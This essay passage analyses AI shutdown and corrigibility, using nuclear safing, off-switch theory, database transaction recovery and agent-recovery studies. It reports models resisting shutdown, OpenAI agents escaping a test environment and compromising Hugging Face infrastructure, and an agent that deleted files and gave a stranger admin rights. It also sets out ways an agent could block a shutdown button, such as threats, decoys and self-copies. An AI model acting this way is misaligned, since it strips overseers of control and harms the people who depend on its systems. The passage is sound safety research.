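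The official account gives no percentage. Popular histories often put the share at 75 percent or more, a figure the account neither confirms nor rules out. Livermore eventually replaced the warhead's primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest, with one that was one-point safe without a mechanical device.

The dud W47s were the warheads in the fleet least likely to cause an accidental nuclear explosion. But a dud in its missile looked just like a working warhead, so the Navy depended on inspections to find the fault. The W47 shows that a safe default can defeat the purpose of a machine while everything appears normal. It is not evidence against mechanical safing in general, since Kidder reports more than twenty years of successful use in other weapons.

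The Defense Department accepts some of this risk deliberately. Miller and colleagues list warhead requirements in order of priority, with nuclear safety first and operational reliability fourth, behind size and weight and protection against plutonium dispersal. When two requirements conflict, designers are supposed to favor the higher one.

That ranking is tolerable partly because a nuclear force has spares. If one warhead in five were a dud, at random, and planners aimed two at every target, both would fail at only one target in 25. Bombers and land-based missiles could also cover for a faulty submarine warhead. But if three warheads in four were duds, both would fail at more than half the targets. Different weapons may also share a fault. Miller and colleagues describe seven designs from the 1950s and 1960s that proved unexpectedly sensitive to the aging of their radioactive material, two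 of which gave only half the expected yield when tested in an aged condition. They were arguing for continued nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to emphasize such cases, but because of these cases a planner still cannot simply assume that the substitutes will work.

The other reason is that no one uses a warhead from hour to hour. It deters by making an attack look too dangerous, and an enemy who doesn't know which warheads are duds has to assume that any of them might work. The W47's defect would have mattered a great deal in a war, but in peacetime Livermore had time to develop and test a new primary while the old warheads stayed in their missiles. When the software that balances a power grid stops working, customers notice within minutes.

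## The shutdown problem and its assumption that off is safe

Most theoretical research on stopping AI is about whether an agent will accept a halt, which is a separate question from whether people are safe once it has halted. An agent can accept a halt that leaves people unsafe, or resist one that would be safe.

| | The halt is harmless | The halt does harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts it | A chess program that has no information about its own off switch | An agent that runs the cranes on a building site and stops with a load in the air |
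| The agent resists it | A research agent that copies itself to another server so that it can go on collecting facts | An agent that balances a power grid and locks its operators out |

The shutdown problem is about whether an agent resists being turned off, which is the difference between the table's rows. The comparison with nuclear weapons is about whether turning the agent off is safe, which is the difference between the columns. If engineers stopped the grid agent from resisting shutdown, it would move up a row, but halting it could still lead to a blackout.

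Resistance to shutdown is also a practical concern. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews tests in which some leading AI models resisted shutdown. According to Perez, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Operators need agents that accept a halt, but the main theories of how to build them either assume that the off state is safe or leave others to make it safe.

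### Making an agent indifferent to its button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the problem formally for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, build other agents only if they obey the button too, and do its job as long as nobody has pressed the button.

In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent chooses its actions using a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The obvious design gives the agent one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and switches from the first to the second when the programmers press the button.

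Suppose work is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 2, and the programmers will press the shutdown button half the time. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect 6. If it can block the button by giving up 1, it can expect 9, so it blocks the button. If shutdown is instead worth far more than 10, the agent gains from having the button pressed. If it can't reach the button itself, it may do something alarming enough to make the programmers press it.

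A proposal called utility indifference balances the two sides exactly. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a compensating amount f, where

f = (expected value of work if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutdown if somebody does).

In the example, f is 8, which makes both branches worth 10. The agent will no longer give up anything to change the chance of a press.

The compensation can give an agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it can expect 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected earnings if nobody presses it are 10, and the agent receives that amount in compensation after tails. The agent therefore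 builds the arm, because doing so raises what it can expect from 5 to 10.

Another flaw is that the method makes the agent indifferent to the button by making it indifferent to how badly a shutdown goes. Suppose the agent is about to write the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and with a little extra effort it could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it will not make that effort, however small. If leaving out the safeguard lowered the value of shutdown from 2 to −1,000, the compensation would rise from 8 to 1,010, and the total would still be 10.

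A later variant, causal indifference, removes this flaw. It gives the agent a reason to prepare for a shutdown instruction but no reason to keep the human properly informed, according to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023).

Soares and colleagues recognized that a safe shutdown needs its own definition. Their proofs assume that programmers can write down a utility function for shutting down, but they concede in a footnote that this is unrealistic because defining safe shutdown is "a difficult problem in its own right". An agent on a single computer could save its state and turn off the power. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of the machinery at once. If it had to take down what it had built, parts of the agent would need to keep running for hours or days.

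### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

An agent that learns from experience may also learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it has more reason to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it brought in the boxes.

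Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior rather than an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the agent follows an "interruption policy" its designers supply, such as stepping back from a cliff or standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it chooses actions as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

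Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates an action's value as if the agent will take the best available action next, so a forced action doesn't distort the estimate. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. A Sarsa agent therefore learns to avoid places where people interrupt it, unless its designers replace the forced action in the estimate with the one the agent would have chosen.

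The proofs rely on conditions that limit how well they apply to deployed agents. While the agent is learning, it must sometimes ignore the button so that it can explore, though its chance of obeying rises toward certainty over time. The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other in a finite time, which rules out permanent damage from an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong drop this assumption for an idealized agent that no computer could run, and prove the weaker result that the agent chooses well on average over time.

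In every version, the designers have to know what the agent should do while interrupted. Standing still suits the warehouse robot better than the crane. Orseau and Armstrong come closest to this issue in their conclusion, where they consider interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as an hour off every night. The agent should then arrange its current tasks so that the break does little damage. They say this "may require a completely different solution".

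### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about which kinds of agent will interfere with a shutdown button. Here, saying that an agent prefers something means only that it acts as if it does.

The first theorem covers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. The result holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

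- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not mind, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.
- It does not mind how probability is divided among outcomes that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
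- It prefers a better chance of the outcome it prefers.

Most of these are hard to give up in a useful agent. The third is the obvious one to give up, since developers could try to train an aversion to tampering. Thornley replies that an agent has many ways to stop people from pressing a shutdown button, including threats, misleading arguments, decoy buttons and copies of itself that ignore the signal. Training against each known method might make the agent averse only to those methods. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it has enough to gain from tampering.

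The first theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why such agents are rare. It adds the condition of completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. If a complete and transitive agent ranks two options equally, anything better than one of them must also be better than the other.

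Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can make between zero and five discoveries in a run, which is short if the shutdown button is pressed and long if it isn't. The agent always prefers more discoveries when runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them, so it has a preference in at least 30. Since pressing the button determines the length of the run, the agent will usually care whether it is pressed.

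The third theorem concerns patience, the willingness to give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather make 101 discoveries in the second period than 50 in the first. If a press of the shutdown button would end its work after the first period, it will give up those 50 discoveries and use the effort to prevent the press. More patient agents will give up more to prevent it, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful. The theorem again requires the agent's preferences to be complete, transitive and independent of what other options are available. The agent must also care only about what it achieves in each period and when it is shut down.

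In Thornley's model, the branch in which someone presses the button ends when the agent shuts down. The theorems hold whether the shutdown leaves a list of facts unfinished or a city without power. But these consequences can affect whether the agent would rather prevent the press or cause it. An agent that correctly valued keeping the city's lights on would have one more reason to prevent it.

Thorstad doubts that dangerous agents are as hard to stop as the theorems suggest. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, so an agent that cares about people's wishes might prefer to continue before the request and to stop after it, much as Thorstad's dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. This reply works only if the agent cares about people's wishes, at least when someone states them emphatically. Thornley studies shutdown buttons because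 developers may not be able to count on agents always doing what people want.

Thornley suggests giving agents incomplete preferences, so that they have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents this way in simple grid games. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game and chose among the lengths almost at random. Thorstad objects that such an agent will often pass up a longer game even if it offers far more coins. In continuous work, an agent that makes no effort to keep itself running would need somebody else to do it.

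### Obedience first, and shutdown as a goal

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes ranking obedience to the shutdown button above everything else. A finite bonus for obeying cannot guarantee this, because an agent may have any number of tasks. If the bonus is worth 25 and each task is worth 10, the agent will give up two tasks to obey, but not three. An infinite bonus would give every obedient option the same infinite value, so the agent would have no basis for preferring good work to bad.

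Their solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's shutdown instruction, and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties. It therefore obeys an order to shut down no matter how much task value is lost, and works normally when there is no such order.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that this rule is easier to apply than a rule such as "do not kill", which on a strict reading would forbid driving because any trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They say shutdown only requires that the systems and people around the agent can reach a safe state once it is off. For example, pilots can switch off an autopilot because a qualified person is there to fly the aircraft. The solution therefore assumes that the agent's surroundings make shutdown safe. If the pilot is missing, or there is no other safe state to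 enter, an agent with the same ranking would still give up control when told to shut down.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice, building on a proposal in *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024). The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Designers would make the inner one weak enough for any dangerously capable AI to escape, and put an off button just outside it. The AI would do its work as long as it could not reach the button, but if it became dangerously capable, it would escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off.

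This looks more like a weak link than anything else in the theory, because the capability that creates the danger also brings about the shutdown. But a capacitor melts whatever anyone believes or intends, while Conitzer's informal proof needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous level of capability lies above a lower level that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI at an intermediate level before they build a more capable one.
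- That AI does escape and press the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers them mainly to show how hard it would be to make a foolproof arrangement. Soares and colleagues had raised another difficulty, that an agent seeking shutdown may manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

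The argument also assumes that the off state is harmless. Conitzer writes that if a capable AI shuts itself down without doing its work, there is "no harm done", but later in the same paper describes a case in which a shutdown would do harm. People come to depend on a powerful AI, perhaps for their survival, and one day it finds a way to switch itself off. They might go back to less capable models if the damage is not too immediate. But if the AI used a widely publicized discovery to switch itself off, the older models might do the same. Conitzer therefore recommends escape puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never.

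### The Off-Switch Game with a costly off state

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets the value of being off at zero. In the game, a robot works for a human's benefit but is unsure how much a proposed action would be worth to that human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps the same value for being off.

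A rational human who knows what the action is worth allows it when its value is above zero and presses the switch when it is below. Writing U for the value of the action, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

gain = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by simply acting. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, which gives the robot a reason to leave the switch working.

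Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 6 more than switching off, the next best option.

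Now let being off cost C, because other people depend on the robot's work. Everything else stays the same.

| Cost of being off | What the human does if the action is bad | Value of deferring | Best value without deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches the robot off | 6 | 0, by switching itself off | 6 |
| 15 | Switches the robot off | 0 | −2, by acting | 2 |
| 25 | Lets it continue | −2 | −2, by acting | 0 |

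When C = 15, the human still stops the bad action, because losing 15 is better than losing 20. Deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. The robot's best alternative is to act at once, which is worth −2, since switching itself off would now give −15. The switch still works and the robot still has a reason not to disable it, but each use does three-quarters as much harm as it prevents.

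When C = 25, being off is worse than even the bad action, so a rational human doesn't press the switch. The robot goes ahead whether or not it defers, so deferring gains nothing. The switch protects nobody, even if it works perfectly and the robot always obeys. If asking the human took any time or effort, the robot would do better not to ask.

Between these cases, the gain first rises, from 6 at C = 0 to 7.2 at C = 2, because switching itself off is still the robot's best alternative and gets worse as C increases. After that, acting at once is the best alternative, and each further unit of C reduces the gain by 0.4. The gain reaches zero at C = 20, where being off is as bad as the harmful action.

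None of this contradicts the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of off to zero "without loss of generality", which is mathematically correct because only differences in value affect the choices. With C = 25, the value of off could be zero and the value of the action +35 or +5. The formula then gives a gain of zero, because no outcome is worse than off. But assigning off a value of zero does not imply that a switched-off robot is harmless.

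Human error also matters more when switching off does harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. Suppose the human in the numerical example always stops a bad action but also stops a good one by mistake a fraction e of the time. When switching off does no harm, the gain from deferring is 6 − 6e, which is positive unless the human stops every good action. When C = 15, the gain is 2 − 15e, which is negative if the human makes this mistake more than about 13 percent of the time. Above that rate, a robot that correctly works out what is best for the human will bypass the switch.

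Carey and Everitt account for this issue in their definition of control. They call an agent obedient if it shuts down whenever the human asks, and a human vigilant if they ask whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. An obedient agent can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant human then has no reason to ask. Carey and Everitt therefore also require the agent to be cautious, meaning that people could shut it down at any point without ending up, on average, below a neutral level of well-being.

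When all three properties hold, the agent provably leaves people no worse off than neutral. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, the human asks and the agent stops, so the result is always at least as good as stopping. Caution guarantees that stopping is itself no worse than neutral. The robot with C = 25 can be obedient and have a vigilant human, but it is not cautious, and neither is the robot with C = 15. The definition requires engineers to show that the off state is safe, but it does not specify how to build a cautious agent for a power grid.

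### Doing nothing as the baseline

Research on side effects has made a similar assumption. It aims to keep an agent from causing damage not mentioned in its instructions, such as breaking a vase while fetching coffee. Conitzer suggests combining this work with a shutdown goal, so that the AI presses its button and changes nothing else.

One common method of limiting side effects subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline, which is often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline avoids penalizing the agent for changes that would have occurred anyway, and it works well for a robot standing in a room with a vase. If the robot does nothing, the vase stays whole, so breaking it counts as a side effect.

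The method fails when the agent already controls something. If an agent driving a car at 100 km/h does nothing as the road bends, the car leaves the road within seconds. The baseline is then a crash, so steering safely around the bend counts as a large departure from it. Versions that penalize only losses compared with the baseline would not penalize the steering, but they would not penalize a crash either, since the baseline already contains one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the simpler example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which stopping suddenly may not be passive at all.

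A designer can choose a better baseline for the car, such as slowing down and pulling over, but someone then has to work out in advance what the safe state is. Pulling over is also an action, like an industrial robot's controlled stop, so the agent needs working brakes, steering and sensors to do it.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as published in January 2026, refusing a task never breaks the absolute prohibitions, but it is not automatically safe in other respects. For long autonomous tasks, the constitution describes the moment before a destructive action as the time when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Pausing then usually leaves things as they were, whereas stopping halfway through the action may leave someone to deal with the part already done.

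## What a halted agent leaves behind

Suppose a subscription business has an agent move 10,000 customers from an old billing system to a new one. For each customer, the agent locks the old record so that nobody can change it during the move, copies it, sets up monthly payments in the new system, cancels them in the old one and emails the customer. Partway through, an operator sees that something is wrong and halts the agent, which stops at once without resisting. The halt leaves several things behind:

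- Finished steps: the agent has moved 6,200 customers. If it was copying the wrong prices, these finished steps contain the damage.
- Half-finished steps: one customer has monthly payments set up in both systems.
- Instructions already sent: the bank has a file of 300 payments to collect at midnight.
- Locks: fifty old records are still locked, so staff can't correct an address or cancel a subscription.
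- Promises: the agent has told 80 customers to expect a refund by Friday, and another company's software is waiting for confirmation that its account has moved.

The agent is now inert, but the business is not in a safe state. If nobody acts, the bank collects the payments at midnight, the refunds fall due on Friday, and one customer pays twice at the end of the month.

Staff may not be able to tell which step the agent completed last. *Work Agents* (2026) notes that an outside action can finish before the agent has stored the confirmation, so whoever resumes the job has to check what happened before repeating anything. This can be hard because a crash, a timeout or a lost reply may leave the calling software with only partial evidence of whether an outside service acted (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026).

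### Six places to halt an agent

A model only produces output. When that output calls for sending an email, a conventional program with access to the email account has to send it. Perez therefore lists the model and the program separately among six places where someone can halt an agent. The table applies the list to the billing job.

| Site of the halt | Who usually controls it | What stops | What can carry on |
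|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | New output | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The interfaces to tools | The business using the agent | The agent's access to a billing system or the bank | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | The business or its cloud company | The program | A new copy of the program, if someone starts one elsewhere |
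| The model's servers | The model's provider | Answers to the program's requests | The program, with its earlier requests still under way |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | The model's computing | The program, if it runs on other machines |
| The power supply | The utility or data center | Everything in that building | Everything outside it |

The bank collects the 300 payments in all of these cases. Perez calls the effects an agent has already produced outside its own software "the blind spot of stop". Cutting the power is the most thorough of the six halts, but it can destroy or corrupt the logs staff need to work out which customers the agent had moved.

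The list is incomplete. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them as a group.

For the billing job, the best place to halt the agent is probably at the tool interfaces. Withdrawing the agent's write access while leaving the servers running prevents new damage and preserves the logs, provided the agent has no other route to the billing systems. It also leaves the locks and the customer's two sets of payments in place.

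### Why a half-finished transaction can get stuck

Database engineers have studied interrupted jobs for more than forty years. Their main tool is the transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. Jim Gray's 1981 paper *The Transaction Concept* gave transactions three properties: atomicity (all or nothing), durability (the effects survive failures) and consistency (the change is a correct one). Within a single database, a halt mid-transaction does little harm, because the database discards the unfinished changes when it restarts.

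A move between two databases is harder, because both have to reach the same decision. The standard method is two-phase commit, which *A Transaction Model* (Gray, 1980) discusses. As lecture slides from the University of Washington describe it, a coordinator first asks every participant whether it can commit, meaning make its part of the change permanent. If every participant votes yes, the coordinator tells them all to commit. Otherwise, it tells them all to abort. Nobody may change a decision afterward.

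Suppose one customer has a $40 credit. The old billing system has to subtract it and the new one has to add it, with the agent's program as coordinator. The old system saves its planned change, locks the record and votes yes. Then the operator halts the program, and no further message arrives. Two different histories are possible:

- The new system also voted yes, and the coordinator told it to commit just before the halt. The new system now shows a $40 credit. If the old system aborts, it keeps its own $40 and the customer has $80.
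- The new system voted no, and the coordinator decided to abort. If the old system commits, it subtracts its $40 and the customer has nothing.

The old system has received the same messages in both cases, so it can't safely choose on its own. It could have aborted freely before voting, but now that it has voted yes, it has to keep the record locked until it receives the decision. It can query the new system, and it will learn the outcome if the new system has received the decision or voted no. But if the new system has also voted yes and is waiting, the coordinator may still have decided to commit and notified someone else, such as the customer.

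Engineers call this blocking. *Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery* notes that the participant waits until it can reach its coordinator again, and that its locks can meanwhile delay unrelated transactions. An ordinary crash usually ends with a restart, but an operator who halted an agent because it seemed dangerous may never want to restart it, so someone has to find the coordinator's log and finish the transaction by hand.

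In *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (1981), Dale Skeen worked out which protocols let the surviving sites carry on after a failure. In two-phase commit, one participant can irreversibly carry out a decision while another still has no information about it. Three-phase commit prevents this by adding a step. As *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023) describes it, all participants must acknowledge the decision to commit before any of them carries it out.

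If the coordinator stops, the surviving participants can compare messages. If none has received the decision to commit, nobody can have committed yet, and they can all abort. If one has received it, everyone must have voted yes, and they can all commit.

This reasoning assumes that the coordinator and any missing participants have really stopped and that the survivors can still reach each other. If the network splits instead, one group may commit while the other aborts. No protocol can always avoid waiting when the network splits or when all the sites fail together.

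Another solution is to use several coordinators. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes a protocol with 2F + 1 coordinators that makes progress as long as F + 1 of them are working. It can tolerate the loss of one coordinator out of three, or two out of five. Ordinary two-phase commit is the case F = 0, where losing the only coordinator blocks the protocol. Adding coordinators requires more messages.

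Extra coordinators help only if they keep running when the agent is halted. Three copies of the agent's program on one server all stop together, and an operator who distrusts the agent will want to stop every copy anyway. The coordinator should be ordinary software outside the agent, so that it can settle open transactions after the agent stops.

Many outside services can't take part in such a protocol. An email server, for example, has no state in which it has guaranteed delivery of a message but can still withdraw it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* argues that better recovery software alone will not solve this problem, because agents and tools lack a contract at their interface.

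### Which actions someone can undo

When a business can't run the whole job as a single transaction, the cleanup depends on what kinds of action the agent took. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which software can only partly restore. Actions on the outside world fall roughly into three classes.

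| Class | Examples | What someone can do after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file that has a saved earlier version; changing a database entry whose old value is in a log | Restore the earlier version |
| Compensable | Charging a card; booking a hotel with a cancellation fee | Refund or cancel, with some cost left over |
| Irreversible | Sending an email; deleting the only copy of a file; moving a physical object | Correct, apologize or repair |

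An action's class depends partly on the circumstances. Restoring an old price in a database is easy until the bank has charged customers the new one. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats money transfers as irreversible, although a recipient may agree to send the money back.

For the middle class, engineers use compensating actions, which offset earlier actions they cannot erase. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the approach in 1987 under the name "sagas". They divided a long job into steps and gave each step a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

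Researchers have adapted this idea to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it plans the job and runs them in reverse order after a failure. Another system, STRATUS, has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them if the situation has worsened. The tools are still immature. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reports failures with SagaLLM's published code, which needed part of the algorithm added and errors in generated code fixed before it could be tested.

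A compensating action is also new work. Unlike a weak link, which makes a weapon safe by failing, it requires things to keep working. To refund a customer, someone needs to know the right amount and have a working payment system and software that still runs after the halt. The halted agent can't issue the refund, and an operator who restarts it to do so may have to halt it again partway through.

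Restoring an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, can make it repeat work. If the business restores the billing agent from a checkpoint made when it had moved 6,000 customers, its list will be missing the 200 it moved afterwards. The agent will move those 200 again and may set up a second series of payments for each.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists five ways in which going back to a checkpoint can go wrong:

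- The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's internal state.
- Its parts come from different moments.
- The outside world no longer matches it.
- The agent makes different choices when it repeats the work.
- It contains no record of some outside effects.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent scans a software folder, removes malicious code and prepares the folder for release. Recovery restores the folder to its state before the cleanup but keeps the agent's memory from after the scan. The agent may then release the malicious code as verified.

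*AgentRewind* (2026) deals with this mismatch by restoring the agent's context and environment together while keeping a memory of earlier attempts, but no checkpoint system can recall a sent email. *ElephantAgent* (2026) protects an agent's stored state from tampering, but if a crash comes after an outside effect and before the system records it, repeating the request can duplicate the effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that ways to undo outside effects such as payments and deletions are rarer still.

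A business should keep the records it needs for recovery out of the agent's reach. Perez describes an agent on a public messaging platform that obeyed a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to the stranger. It had stopped, but its owner had lost material needed to restart it and control of the account.

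### How well agents recover

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of recovery so far. The researchers built 36 office jobs, such as renewing a subscription or changing the structure of a database, and held back 12 for the main tests. An agent did each job twice under the same settings, once normally and once with a fault. The researchers counted recoveries only where the agent had succeeded without the fault, so they could separate poor recovery from poor skill at the job.

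The main study tested a fault in which the outside service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation never arrived. Two small open models completed 84 percent of the jobs normally but recovered from the fault in only 47 percent of cases. When the software retried, it produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53 percent of all trials. Two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79 percent of the jobs normally and recovered from 21 percent of the faults by retrying.

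The moment of the fault made a large difference. The commercial models recovered at these rates in the four jobs that allowed a comparison:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the result, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

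The identifier is a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and return the earlier result instead of acting twice. It can't repair a change that stopped halfway, because someone has to find out what is missing and supply it. Checking first helped in only one of the four jobs that had stopped this way. In that job, the agent found that a new cloud service was already running, so it could move on to directing traffic there. In another, the interrupted process had left a lock file behind, and the retry failed because nothing removed it.

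Much of the remedy depends on the services. Only three of the twelve jobs used services that recognized identifiers. When Sah and colleagues added this feature to all twelve, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33 to 97 percent, with no duplicates. The researchers added the check-first method after their main study. The results come from simulated services with a single fault per run, whereas a real halt may interrupt dozens of actions at once.

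Sah and colleagues created the faults deliberately, while Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied failures that agents caused themselves. They analyzed 13,988 recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, email, payment and other applications, where the agents worked by writing blocks of code. In about 1,900 cases, a block failed after the code reached at least one instruction to change something. In 71 percent of those cases, the agent then issued the same changes again.

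The researchers replayed 200 of these cases and confirmed from the databases that 145 had stopped halfway. In 30 of the 143 they could judge, the agent's next steps did harm, meaning they changed something in a way the task did not allow. The rate was about 25 percent after adjusting for the mix of older and newer models, with a margin from 16 to 34 percent. The agent had not repaired the harm by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases.

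Twenty of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect, and four destroyed something that already existed. In three cases, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. The other six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Trofimov and Novikov acknowledge that some of these might have happened without the failure. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping application, so the rate may not apply to other kinds of work.

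The study also suggests that identifiers may not solve the problem when the agent has to supply them. In a small pilot of 17 cases, the model often gave the same operation a new identifier after rewriting its code, so the service treated the repeat as a new request. Deriving the identifier from the content of the request would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have treated changes that the task required as repeats, such as adding a product again after the agent had cleared the cart.

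A business can test its arrangements before it has to halt an agent for real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the step with the most dangerous outside effect and killing the agent's process just after the effect occurs but before it is fully recorded. A replacement should then return the recorded result, bring the outside system to the same state as before, or stop and report that the state is unknown. The natural test for the billing agent is to kill it just after the bank accepts the payment file.

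### Holding actions back

Another approach is to delay actions until someone has checked them, so that a halt leaves less to undo. If the billing agent's payment file and emails wait in a queue until the business has checked the whole batch, an operator who halts the agent before then can delete the queue, and the bank never receives the file. Early nuclear weapons were safe in a similar way, because the nuclear capsule stayed out of the bomb until shortly before use.

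*Atomix* combines such a queue with compensating actions. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and sends a confirmation email. The software lets the reservations go through at once because it can cancel them, but it holds the email. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the system on 30 customer-service tasks for an online shop, with a 30 percent chance of a fault at each tool call, a rate set high to stress the system. It finished 17 of the 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other debris, while most of the alternatives, including a version of sagas, managed between 0 and 2. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, with 16. The queue made more of a difference in a separate test with emails, where it held back all 500 messages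 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back a task's outside effects until it has checked the task as a whole. This can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to a staff channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they may leak the key. Across 45 risky jobs, unprotected agents broke the rules every time. Methods based on existing defenses caught 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon caught all 45. When Cordon canceled a task, it typically restored the local files in about four milliseconds.

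Both teams tested their own systems on tasks they had partly designed themselves, so the perfect scores may not carry over to other work. Neither system can take back an effect once it has been released. Mohammadi and colleagues note that if a job must release several irreversible actions, one may go out and the next may fail, and no software above the tools can rule this out. A halt during the release therefore still leaves the job half finished. Their queue also relies on each action being labeled correctly, so an email mislabeled as reversible goes out at once.

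The larger limit is that some work can't be delayed. Collecting subscription payments a day late does little harm, but an agent that keeps a power grid in balance can't hold its instructions to generators until someone has checked the afternoon's work as a whole. Some agents also need the real result of an action, such as a booking number, before they can take the next step.

### Permissions that run out

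These remedies reduce or repair what a halt leaves behind, but they don't stop an agent, and most of them need working software. The closest counterpart to a weak link is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it, such as a password that expires after an hour or a license that a chip needs to keep computing.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a detailed design for chips. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, every one controlling some function that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

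1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
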